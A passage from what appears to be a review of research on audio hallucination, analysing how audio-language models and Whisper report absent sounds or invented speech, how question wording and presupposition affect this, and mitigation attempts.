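This fits the proposed explanation, but a model might also confuse barking and whimpering because they come from the same animal and can sound alike, without having learned anything misleading from captions. A fairer test would compare absent sounds that are equally similar to what is in the clip but differ in how often captions pair them with it. The audio questions also include no rare, unrelated sounds, so the benchmark can't show how many extra false alarms result from a sound simply being common.

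The results again vary widely between models. Qwen2-Audio recognised 98.5% of the present events but also accepted 65.5% of the absent ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, accepting 94% of present events and 85.5% of absent ones, and GroundingGPT said yes to every question. Reka Core said yes to only 25% of present events and 24% of absent ones, and VideoLLaMA2 said yes to 77.5% and 6%. Leng and colleagues describe both of these models as cautious and suggest that safety training is the reason. But Reka Core's answers carried almost no information about the recording, while VideoLLaMA2 had the highest sensitivity of any model on this test (d′ about 2.3).

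A picture can also suggest a sound. Another part of the benchmark used videos that showed a silent object, such as a hammer lying on a workbench. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly reported 66% of the absent sounds in these videos as present. As the researchers blurred the picture in one such case, VideoLLaMA2 became less likely to report the absent sound.

### Filtering out near misses

Lee and colleagues object that the 2024 sampling can mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose a clip has the label "bird" but not the label "animal". The sampler may pick "animal" as an absent sound, and a model that says yes to both is then right twice but gets a hallucination on its record. Popular and adversarial sampling may be especially prone to this, since broad labels tend to be frequent and to appear alongside narrower ones. (They describe the earlier questions as built from nouns in captions. The 2024 paper used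 labels for its yes/no questions and nouns for scoring descriptions, but the objection applies to either.)

To avoid the problem, they built a much larger set from the captions of 71,174 AudioCaps clips. A language model extracted the events in each caption as pairs of a source and an action or texture, such as (dog, barking), and ignored anything the caption mentioned only as a possibility. Human annotators then merged different names for the same thing, so that "kitten" became "cat" and "people" became "person". The researchers kept event types that occurred more than 20 times, which left 145,236 events of 578 types.

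They chose absent events with the help of ReCLAP, an audio-text embedding model, which maps recordings and sentences to vectors in one space so that matching pairs lie close together. The procedure for each clip was:

1. For every event in the clip, rank all event types by the similarity of their descriptions' vectors to that event's vector.
2. Remove the closest 30%, or about 173 of the 578.
3. Keep only the types that survive this for every event in the clip.
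4. Draw five of them at random.

This gave about 356,000 questions about absent events. ReCLAP evidently captures something about how events sound. For splashing water, it ranks rain 16th and sizzling oil 25th, whereas a text-only embedding model ranks sizzling oil 230th and would not have filtered it out.

The filter handles overlapping labels such as "bird" and "animal", but it also removes most of the questions that a poor listener would get wrong. For example, a clip of splashing water never comes with a question about sizzling oil. The remaining absent events are easier to reject, so false-alarm rates on them are probably lower than they would be on sounds that resemble something in the clip.

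The tested models produced far fewer false alarms than those of 2024. Qwen3-Omni-30B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 3% to 21% of the absent events, depending on the model and the wording. It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the filter, because these models are also newer, and Qwen2.5-Omni had accepted just 2% of random absent sounds in *HalluAudio* without such a filter.

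### Busier scenes

About a quarter of the clips contain one event, half contain two, and the rest contain three to five. As the number of events rises from one to five, the hit rate falls by about 29 percentage points and the false-alarm rate rises by about 8 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that complex audio strengthens a bias towards yes.

The hit rate is 29 points lower and the false-alarm rate 8 points higher, so with equal numbers of present and absent events, the share of yes answers falls by about 10 points. This doesn't look like a growing bias towards yes, which would make the model say yes more often about both present and absent events.

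This example uses invented starting values to show the effect on the two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). If a model has H = 0.95 and F = 0.04 on clips with one event, d′ is 1.64 + 1.75 = 3.4 and c is about +0.05. On clips with five events, it would have H = 0.66 and F = 0.12, so d′ would be 0.41 + 1.17 = 1.6 and c would be +0.4. The model would lose more than half of its sensitivity, and its criterion would move towards no. Other plausible starting values also give a large loss of sensitivity, with a criterion that stays about the same or moves somewhat towards no.

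The models' confidence fits this reading. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In busier clips the models were less confident in their correct answers, both yes and no, whereas a stronger bias towards yes should have made them more confident in correct yes answers. Confidence in wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

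A busy clip is understandably harder, because five sounds in ten seconds will often overlap and each has less time to itself. The captions may also explain part of the fall in hits, since a single captioned event is usually the most prominent one, while five captioned events probably include some that are faint or brief. Clips with five events are also rare, at 0.5% of the set or roughly 350 clips, and the filter leaves a smaller and different pool of absent events for them. Isolating the effect of a busy scene would require adding sounds to the same recording one at a time and asking the same questions after each addition.

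Clips in which the model recognised at least three-quarters of the present events had almost as many false alarms as the rest (see the first section). For the 96% of clips with three events or fewer, this meant recognising all of them. False alarms may still depend on how well the model hears, because it can recognise every event in a clip for two reasons. It may hear the clip well, which should go with fewer false alarms, or it may be more likely to answer yes to any question about that clip, which should go with more. These two effects could largely cancel out.

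### Wording as a shift of criterion

The 2024 study had already found that wording matters. Across the five ways of asking, SALMONN-7B's F1 on random absent sounds had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with less than one point for the caption system with ChatGPT. Every model scored notably high when asked "Have you noticed the sound of [object]?"

Lee and colleagues combined four questions with three instructions to answer only yes or no, and ran all 12 prompts on the whole set. Prompts that raised the hit rate generally raised the false-alarm rate as well. For two models, a single prompt gave the highest value of both rates and another gave the lowest value of both, so d′ and c can be calculated from the published figures:

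| Model and question | H | F | Accuracy on equal numbers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "Can you hear a sound of …?" | 91.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% | 2.59 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "Is there any occurrence of …?" | 86.4% | 5.6% | 90.4% | 2.69 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, "In this audio, is there any …?" | 90.9% | 11.2% | 89.9% | 2.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, "Is there any occurrence of …?" | 79.3% | 3.9% | 87.7% | 2.58 | +0.47 |

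The wording of the question barely changes sensitivity but shifts the criterion considerably. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, one wording produces nearly three times as many false alarms as the other, yet the model separates present from absent events equally well under both. A developer who picks the wording with the fewest false alarms therefore makes the model less likely to answer yes, which lowers its hit rate by 12 points, without making it better at detecting sounds.

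Wording affects Audio Flamingo 3 the most. Its false-alarm rate is 3.4% for "Does this audio contain the sound of …?" and 21.0% for "Is there any occurrence of …?", with the same instruction to answer in one word. Its hit rates for these two prompts aren't published, but its hit rates over all 12 prompts range from 75.8% to 94.2%. Wherever in this range the two hit rates lie, the criterion is further towards no for the first question. The range also implies that d′ is at least 2.5 for the first question and at most 2.4 for the second, so the criterion may not be the only thing that changes. A gap this small could also arise because the formulas assume an equal spread of evidence for present and absent sounds.

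No wording kept false alarms low for every model. "Is there any occurrence of …?" drew the fewest false alarms from Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but the most from Audio Flamingo 3.

Wording also changes how a busy scene affects the scores. When clips went from one event to five, prompts with a larger fall in hits tended to have a smaller rise in false alarms, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.95 across the four models. Different thresholds for answering yes would produce roughly this pattern, because a more lenient threshold accepts more of the faint sounds in a busy clip but also more of the absent ones.

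### Why paraphrases seemed harmless

*HalluAudio* appears to contradict all this. Its researchers paraphrased 1,000 questions by hand and tested five models on both versions. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and by 0.7 on average. They conclude that surface wording has little influence on the models' behavior.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for that conclusion, because gains on present sounds can cancel losses on absent ones. The two prompts for Qwen3-Omni in the table differ by about a quarter of a point in accuracy, but one produces twice as many false alarms as the other. The model would have looked almost perfectly stable in a paraphrase test that reported only accuracy.

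The design of the paraphrase test could also hide an effect. Lee, Jung and Lee applied each wording to every clip, so its influence added up over hundreds of thousands of answers. In the paraphrase test, each question got its own rewording. If some rewordings pushed a model towards yes and others towards no, even the total number of yes answers might have stayed the same. Many of the questions also asked about things like counts or loudness, where the answer need not be yes or no. The multi-event study included none of the five models, so they may really be less sensitive to wording. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for the original and reworded questions would resolve most of these uncertainties.

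The form of the answer seems to matter as well. *AudioMotionBench* (2025) gives models statements about how a sound source moves and asks whether they are true or false. Kimi-Audio accepted 19% of the true statements and about 16% of the false ones. It barely distinguished the two, as in *HalluAudio*, but it leaned strongly towards rejection instead of acceptance. In *VocalGrad* (2026), where one of the two possible answers is "increase", Gemini 3 Flash chose it for 2.1% of the questions about echo and MiMo-Audio for 90.9%. Motion and echo are difficult subjects, and the models may give a default answer when they can't tell. That default evidently depends on the model and the question, and it isn't always the affirmative answer.

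## Questions that take the missing sound for granted

A question can assume that a sound is present instead of asking whether it is. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a recording of ocean waves with no seagulls in it. When they asked "Is the sound of seagulls audible?", the model answered no. When they asked how far away the seagulls seemed to be, it confidently described seagulls that weren't in the recording.

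"How far away are the seagulls?" is a presupposing question, meaning one that takes the sound for granted. The natural answer is a distance, and "no" isn't a grammatical reply. If the recording has no seagulls, the model can only answer correctly by rejecting the premise, which nobody has asked it to check.

### The same sounds, asked about in two ways

The clips came from AudioCaps, from Clotho, which also covers everyday sounds, and from MusicCaps, which covers music. Gemini 3 Pro compared the captions of each clip and threw out clips whose captions conflicted, which left about 8,000. For each of these it listed the sounds in the captions and then made up four that the captions didn't mention. Two were random, such as beeping in a nature recording, and two were plausible, such as a cow or a dog in an outdoor scene. (The same procedure, run on separate clips, produced a training set called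 AHA-Guard.)

Each made-up sound appeared in a direct question and in one that presupposed it, such as "How many times does a cow moo in the recording?" Both questions ask about the same sound and the same clip, so the choice of sound can't explain a difference in the results.

Open-ended replies need a judge, so GPT-5.2 read each reply together with the correct answer and decided whether the model had treated the absent sound as real. Human judgments matched GPT-5.2's on 92.4% of 200 randomly chosen examples. That equals 184.8 examples, so the figure may be an average over several people, though the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also doesn't give separate agreement rates for the two kinds of question, and a plain "yes" is surely easier to judge than a paragraph. Still, disagreement on about 8% of examples can't account for gaps of 50 points.

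These are the percentages of absent sounds that each model accepted as real:

| Model | Random, direct | Random, presupposing | Plausible, direct | Plausible, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.88 | 59.67 | 22.02 | 71.07 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.90 | 87.05 | 15.63 | 89.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.58 | 68.74 | 28.32 | 79.19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.63 | 76.25 | 21.35 | 85.99 |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.35 | 84.37 | 64.34 | 90.67 |
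| R1-AQA | 71.68 | 79.97 | 80.14 | 77.63 |

The form of the question affected acceptance much more than how well the sound fitted the scene. On average, asking a presupposing question instead of a direct one raised acceptance by 50 percentage points for random sounds and 44 for plausible ones. Choosing a plausible sound instead of a random one raised it by only 13 points for direct questions and 6 for presupposing ones.

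The most striking case is Audio Flamingo 3, which accepted fewer random sounds than any other model when asked directly whether they were present, but more than any other when the question presupposed them. It had also tended to answer no in *HalluAudio*. Evidently, a model that tends to answer no can still accept an absent sound when doing so doesn't require a yes.

### Where the paper and its table disagree

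Seth and colleagues write that presupposing questions consistently raise acceptance across all models, but in the table above, R1-AQA accepted slightly fewer plausible sounds when the question presupposed them. It accepted at least 70% of absent sounds however the researchers asked, so there was little room for an increase.

The researchers also tested recordings that contained misleading speech, which raised acceptance further in most cases. In this condition, 3 of the 12 comparisons between direct and presupposing questions contradicted the paper's claim. Some of the figures are also uncertain because the text and table disagree. For direct questions to Audio Flamingo 3, the text gives 53.40% for random sounds and 67.05% for plausible ones, while the table gives 58.50% and 58.24%. Plausible sounds were clearly harder to reject according to the text, but the table shows almost no difference.

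The abstract's figure for Audio Flamingo 3, 95.35%, isn't in the table. Its figure for Gemini 3 Pro, 79.65%, is in the table but comes from the combination of misleading speech, plausible sounds and questions that presuppose the sound. For ordinary recordings, the figures to use are 59.67% and 71.07%. The main result doesn't depend on these slips, since five of the six models show large gaps for both kinds of sound.

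### What the acceptance rates leave out

The results cover only absent sounds. Without the corresponding rates for sounds that are present, we can't calculate sensitivity, and a model that denied every sound would get a perfect score. But the rates do limit how much a user can learn from a reply. Since the hit rate H is at most 1, a reply that accepts the sound multiplies the odds that the sound is present by at most 1/F, where F is the false-alarm rate.

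Suppose there is a 30% chance that a recording of waves contains gulls, as in the caption example in the first section. Gemini 3 Pro accepts 22.02% of plausible absent sounds when asked directly, so a yes multiplies the odds by at most 4.5, which raises the probability to 66%. For presupposing questions, the acceptance rate is 71.07%, so the odds rise by a factor of at most 1.4 and the probability to 38%. A detailed answer about how far away the gulls are is therefore very weak evidence that the recording contains gulls.

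When a user asks how far away the seagulls are, a model can reasonably raise its estimate of the probability that the recording contains seagulls. People who ask this have usually heard some, and most such questions in ordinary use probably have true premises. The question doesn't justify giving a distance, though, because the user's belief in the gulls contains no information about where they are. Even a model that gives the user's belief more weight than its own analysis of the audio can still reply that it doesn't detect any gulls.

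The two questions also differ in format, since one calls for a yes or no and the other for a description. A fairer comparison would include a question such as "Can you hear seagulls, and if so, how far away are they?", which asks for the same detail without assuming there are seagulls. If models invented distances for that question too, the open-ended format would be part of the cause.

The problem may not depend on audio either. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews work on text-only models, which have trouble identifying and refuting false premises even after training for the task. In one study it describes, models answering health questions were more likely to agree with a false claim when the presupposition was worded more strongly.

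Some of the "absent" sounds may actually be present. In one example on Seth and colleagues' project page, the reference description of a hip-hop track lists a snare, a kick drum and crash cymbals, and states that no hi-hat is ever heard, but Qwen3-Omni described a crisp hi-hat pattern. Another example states that a dancehall track has no drum machine, but Gemini 3 Pro described one. Either model may well have been right, since caption writers seldom list every part of a drum kit. Discarding clips with conflicting captions doesn't help when all the captions omit the same sound. Such errors affect both kinds of question equally, so they can't explain the gap between them, but they could explain part of the difference between plausible and random sounds.

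### Confident answers and attention to the audio

The researchers also examined how confident Qwen2.5-Omni was when it wrongly said yes, using the probability it gave to that word. They report high confidence for 76.3% of plausible sounds and 23.7% of random ones. These figures cannot be rates over all the absent sounds in the direct text questions, because the model said yes to only 28.32% of the plausible ones.

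The two figures add up to 100, so they may be shares of the model's highly confident false yeses. If so, about three-quarters of those errors concerned plausible sounds. Plausible sounds made up about 55% of all its false yeses to direct questions, assuming equal numbers of each kind. They would still be over-represented among the confident errors, but much less than one would think from comparing 76 with 24. The paper doesn't state the cut-off for high confidence.

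Each time a language model produces a token, it divides its attention among the tokens before it, with weights that add up to one. In a second analysis, Seth and colleagues measured the share that went to the audio tokens at each step of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, and found it was consistently lower for presupposing questions than for direct ones. They conclude that presupposing questions make the model focus less on the audio, and that this makes it more susceptible to hallucination.

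The measurement shows only a correlation. A reply about how far away the seagulls are will refer back to words in the question, and because attention weights add up to one, more attention to text means less for audio. The drop could therefore be a by-product of writing that kind of reply, whether or not the reply is true. It would help to compare presupposing questions that the model accepted with ones it rejected, or with ones about sounds that are in the recording. Even then, the attention a token receives doesn't measure how much it changed the answer.

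Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison for captions, where no question presupposed a sound. They had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 AudioCaps clips and sorted the events in its descriptions into real and invented ones. In the middle layers, where the model attended most to the audio, it did so about as much for invented events as for real ones. In one clip, the model reported real flowing water and an invented bleating goat, drawing on different moments of the recording for each. When the researchers silenced the ten positions it drew on most for the goat, the new description mentioned neither the goat nor the water. In that clip, at least, the invention seems to have depended on something in the audio. Too little attention to the audio therefore doesn't fully explain invented sounds, though the model and the task differ from those in the seagull test.

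Establishing a cause requires changing the audio's influence and seeing whether the answers change. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*. They looked at 1,024 attention heads, units that each distribute attention in their own way, and picked the 20 whose attention to audio was most strongly related to correct answers. They ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. The difference between the model's internal states in the two runs represents what the audio contributed. They took this difference from the layers containing the chosen heads and added a multiple of it to the final state.

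Accuracy on MMAU, a general audio test, rose from 49.2% to 57.3% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 69.4% for R1-AQA. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen heads raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so strengthening the audio's contribution can improve answers. More attention to audio isn't better everywhere, though. The selection ignored the sign of the relationship, so some of the 20 heads may have been ones whose attention to audio went with wrong answers. Glazer and colleagues didn't use presupposing questions. R1-AQA would be an obvious model to try them on, since it accepted about four-fifths of the false premises above.

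### Other false premises about a clip

To build MISHAP-Bench, Soi and colleagues collected 3,000 clips of music, environmental sound and speech, each with a description or a transcript from its source. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a multimodal model, then wrote four open-ended questions per clip. Half of the 12,000 questions concern outside facts, such as who made the recording. The other 6,000 contain a false premise about the clip itself, of one of these types:

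- absent premise: the question asks how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell
- contradicted premise: it asks about drum-kit hits when the percussive sounds come from a guitar
- false negation: it states that a speaker never names William, although he or she does

Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the replies using written criteria for each question. A reply counts as hallucinated if it presents any unsupported claim as fact. Correcting the premise or admitting uncertainty is acceptable. The judge agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of responses, about 4 percentage points below the annotators' agreement with each other. Because the judge had descriptions of the audio but not the audio itself, it could penalize a model for mentioning a real sound that the description omits.

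The table gives hallucination rates for absent premises and false negations. The last column repeats the false-alarm rates from *HalluAudio* for direct questions about random sounds, where that benchmark tested the same model or, for Step-Audio 2, a closely related one.

| Model | Absent premise | False negation | Direct question in *HalluAudio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34.8% | 40.7% | – |
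| MiMo-V2.5 | 48.5% | 47.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6% | 44.0% | 2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.7% | 45.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.6% | 39.3% | 89% |
| Covo-Audio | 69.6% | 68.3% | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 70.1% | 54.4% | – |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.8% | 44.3% | 16% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 83.7% | 47.6% | 37% |
| MiMo-Audio | 90.9% | 50.6% | 5% |

MiMo-Audio rejected almost every random sound in direct questions but did worst on absent premises. Kimi-Audio, which accepted nearly everything in *HalluAudio*, was among the better models here. The two benchmarks use different clips and sounds, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of presupposition, and MISHAP-Bench has no direct questions for comparison. But a developer who chose a model by its direct-question score could easily end up with one that accepts false premises. Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 also appear in *Audio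 Hallucination Attacks* and rank in the same order there, which suggests the two tests measure something similar.

Models hallucinated on 39% to 68% of false negations, which are questions that deny something audible. A bias towards reporting sounds should have made these questions easy to resist, so part of the problem appears to be that models go along with whatever the question states. Absent premises were still harder for nine of the ten models, by as much as 40 points for MiMo-Audio. This could be because models also lean towards reporting sounds, or because it is harder to establish that something is missing. The mix of clips might also affect the gap. The example about William comes from speech, where all the models do better with premises about the clip. A fair comparison would match the types of premise within each kind of audio.

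### When the picture suggests the sound

A video's images can suggest a sound that is absent, as the silent hammer on the workbench did. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* with 300 clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos from cameras people wear during everyday activities. They distinguished foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions produce, from background sounds such as wind or music. The language model LLaMA3-70B wrote questions about sounds that were present and sounds that would fit the scene but were absent. For a clip of a kitchen where nothing is frying, for instance, it might ask where the hissing is coming from.

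The final set has 1,000 questions. GPT-4o scored the answers of four models, with these accuracies:

| Model | Absent, foreground | Absent, background | Present, foreground | Present, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.3% | 39.5% | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 20.7% | 30.4% | 35.2% | 52.6% |
| MiniCPM | 19.3% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 21.2% | 20.5% | 28.5% | 44.5% |

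When asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, VideoLLaMA2 answered that it came from the person's handbag. Qwen2.5-Omni gave an uncertain answer, suggesting a speaker on the bed or a phone.

Only about half of the questions presuppose a sound, and the rest are yes-or-no questions. If the same split holds for questions about absent sounds, a model that accepted every false premise and guessed at random on the other questions would score 25%. The foreground scores are all close to 25%, so we can't tell from them how much harder the presupposing questions were.

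The researchers interpret the lower scores on foreground sounds as a sign that models rely on visual input. The scores support this less clearly for sounds that were present, because those questions asked for the *source* of a foreground sound but often only whether a background sound occurred, which is easier. For absent sounds, three of the four models scored lower on foreground sounds than on background ones, and ImageBind-LLM scored marginally higher.

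The labels are a bigger problem because they started from captions by Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the tested models. Its mistakes could have carried over into the labels, with missed sounds marked "absent" and invented sounds marked "present". This may partly explain its lead on the questions about present sounds. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand to remove redundant and badly formed ones, but they don't report listening to every clip to confirm the answers. A larger egocentric benchmark, *EgoAVU* (2026), also found that models favour the picture and often neglect or invent sounds.

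Muting a video removes any doubt about whether a sound labelled absent is really absent. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could tell if videos of falls, crashes and breaking objects had any sound, first with the original audio and then with silence in its place. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-Omni's from 95.1% to 0.0%. Ming-flash-omni-2.0 did best on the muted videos, but it still recognised the silence only 54.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% accuracy on the originals. Complete silence ought to be the easiest absence to detect, because no other sound could hide a faint one or be mistaken for the missing one.

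For most of these models, then, the picture largely determined the answer, perhaps because of their training on images. According to *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), the probabilities that audio-visual models assign to their next words closely resemble those of the vision-language models they were built from, which had no audio.

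## Speech reported where nobody speaks

*HalluAudio* also includes questions that presuppose speech in recordings that have none. Its noise task has 192 questions, all worded "What does the speaker say in the recording?", and the correct answer is that nobody says anything. The paper prints eleven models' replies to one such clip. MiMo-Audio answered that the speaker says "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash replied, "She asked if I had seen the movie." The paper marks only one reply as correct, Step-Audio-2's statement that there was white noise.

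Another 172 questions ask what a man or a woman says in a recording where no such person speaks. These are the accuracies on both tasks:

| Model | Noise without speech | Absent speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Omni2 | 99.93% | 12.94% |
| Kimi-Audio | 8.40% | 82.57% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.04% | 3.51% |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.62% | 0.58% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.14% | 7.56% |
| Qwen-Audio | 1.86% | 0.13% |
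| Step-Audio-2 | 1.56% | 3.49% |
| Llama-Omni | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.00% | 18.97% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| Pengi | 0.00% | 0.00% |

### What the noise score measures

The printed replies suggest that these scores don't reliably measure whether a model noticed that nobody was speaking. Llama-Omni2, which scored as though it almost always noticed, apologised and claimed to have no access to the recording. Step-Audio-2 correctly described the noise, though its score implies that it almost never noticed.

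Both scores would make sense if the scorer accepted only refusals as correct on this task. The benchmark's keyword matching, as the paper describes it, has no rule for recognising a statement that nobody speaks. "There is white noise" would then count as an error, and so would Pengi's reply, "static", which is about as accurate. But the benchmark can't have accepted refusals consistently, because the paper lists as errors six replies to the absent-speaker task that refuse or ask for more information, including one from Llama-Omni2. The paper doesn't describe how open-ended replies were scored, so the rule would have to be confirmed from the scoring script.

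Some of the scores are also impossible for the stated number of questions. Three runs of 192 questions give 576 answers, so the lowest possible score above zero is 0.17%, but Llama-Omni's is 0.11%. Perhaps the researchers computed these scores from more questions than they describe.

A score near zero on the noise task may therefore combine invented speech with accurate descriptions that the scorer didn't recognise. A score near 100% may come from a stock refusal that has nothing to do with the clip. The benchmark doesn't ask Llama-Omni2 the same question about recordings with speech, so we can't tell whether the model responds to the absence of speech. The printed replies are clearer evidence, since six of the eleven models plainly made up words, but they concern one clip chosen to illustrate the failure.

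### Invented sentences in transcripts

"Thank you for watching!" is also a familiar error of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 version on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". The researchers attribute these phrases to training on video transcripts.

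The particular sound seems to have little influence on the words Whisper invents. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to different lengths, Whisper often produced different text for the same file. It invented words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions.

In the best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used recordings of people talking. They took 13,140 segments, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group. They ran each segment through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and contained extra words. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody said. One speaker said only "pick the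 bread and peanut butter", but a transcript continued with instructions for combining softened butter in a mixing bowl.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and language that falsely implied an authority, such as a newscaster or a website, in 8%. Readers of a medical record or a court transcript could attribute such a sentence to the patient or the defendant.

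Pauses appear to contribute to invented text. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. Aphasia recordings had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for control recordings. By the paper's regression, that difference in pauses multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3. The effect is modest and comes from comparing different recordings, not from lengthening the pauses in the same one. Barański and colleagues added sound to speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of files when they added one second and in 44.5% when they added thirty, although many of these hallucinations repeated earlier text.

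Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so a service that fails on different audio could easily look perfect. The December 2023 retest, in which only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

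More recent recognisers built on language models do report speech where there is none. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR invented text for 25.2% of noise files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%. Whisper itself is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month.

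### Why an empty transcript is hard to produce

Whisper's decoder is a language model that writes the transcript one token at a time until it produces an end marker. To return an empty transcript, it has to rank the end marker above every word at the first step. Noise gives little evidence for any particular word, so the ranking depends heavily on how transcripts usually began in training, an effect Zolkepli also describes.

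Training collections often contain few clips whose correct transcript is empty. Developers commonly train newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out invented text, which makes the data cleaner but also removes these clips. Cutting recordings to the parts with speech has a similar effect. Zolkepli found that Whisper invented words or got stuck repeating itself on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, compared with 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut to speech.

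Whisper's decoder can signal that nobody is speaking by assigning a high probability to a special no-speech token, and the standard software can discard the transcript if this probability exceeds 0.6 (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026). But the same decoder also writes the transcript. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that, even with this rule in force, Whisper large-v3 returned text for 76% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds. Some software for running Whisper leaves out the rule.

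A comparison with another type of recogniser supports this explanation. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the UrbanSound8K clips, while Conformer-CTC did so for 13.52%. A CTC model labels each short stretch of audio with a piece of text or a blank, so it gives an empty transcript when every label is a blank. The two models were also trained on different data, so the output format may not explain the whole gap.

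Rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Barański and colleagues ignored output without letters or numbers, but Wang and colleagues counted any output at all. Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of large-v3's transcripts of 42 clips of room tone, and some output, even if only a full stop, in all of them.

The encoder may carry much of the information that the decoder fails to use. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear rule can detect hallucinations from the encoder's internal activations. By adjusting these activations, they reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

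### Making the decoder quieter

Wang and colleagues tried to find the parts of the decoder responsible for the inventions. Each layer has 20 attention heads, and they switched off one numbered head at a time. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.10%. It also raised the word error rate on clear audiobook speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. (This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken.)

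They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, Whisper produced text for 15.51% of the clips without speech, and its word error rate was almost unchanged at 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder for three passes reduced false text to 0.01% of clips but raised the word error rate to 100%. A model that never outputs text would also score 100%, so this decoder had probably learned to output nothing even when somebody was speaking.

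The small loss of accuracy in *Calm-Whisper* is encouraging, but it was measured on clear audiobook speech, which is a lenient test of whether a model has started to omit real speech. Zolkepli adapted large-v3 with 33 different training settings, using a mixture in which 77% of the clips had an empty transcript. In one setting, the word error rate on audiobooks stayed at 3.5%, but the model recovered only 59.4% of short spoken phrases, down from 69.8%. These were phrases that recognisers tend to output when nobody has said them, such as "thank you for watching", read aloud by synthetic voices in 83 languages.

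As a remedy, he repeated every setting with 22,845 additional clips in which a synthetic voice actually says one of the same phrases. With these clips, models invented fewer words on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 settings and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but its word error rate on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. Some of the gain in recovery may come from familiarity, because the test and training phrases came from the same list and speech generators.

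That model still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech. The original rate was 99.9%, but it overstates how often Whisper fails in general, because Zolkepli collected these recordings by looking for clips on which it failed. The best model also comes from one of the two settings in which the additional clips made the model invent words more often. Without them, the rate was 15.0%, but the model recovered only 51.1% of the spoken phrases. So in this setting, adding spoken phrases made the model more likely to write words both when there was speech and when there was none.

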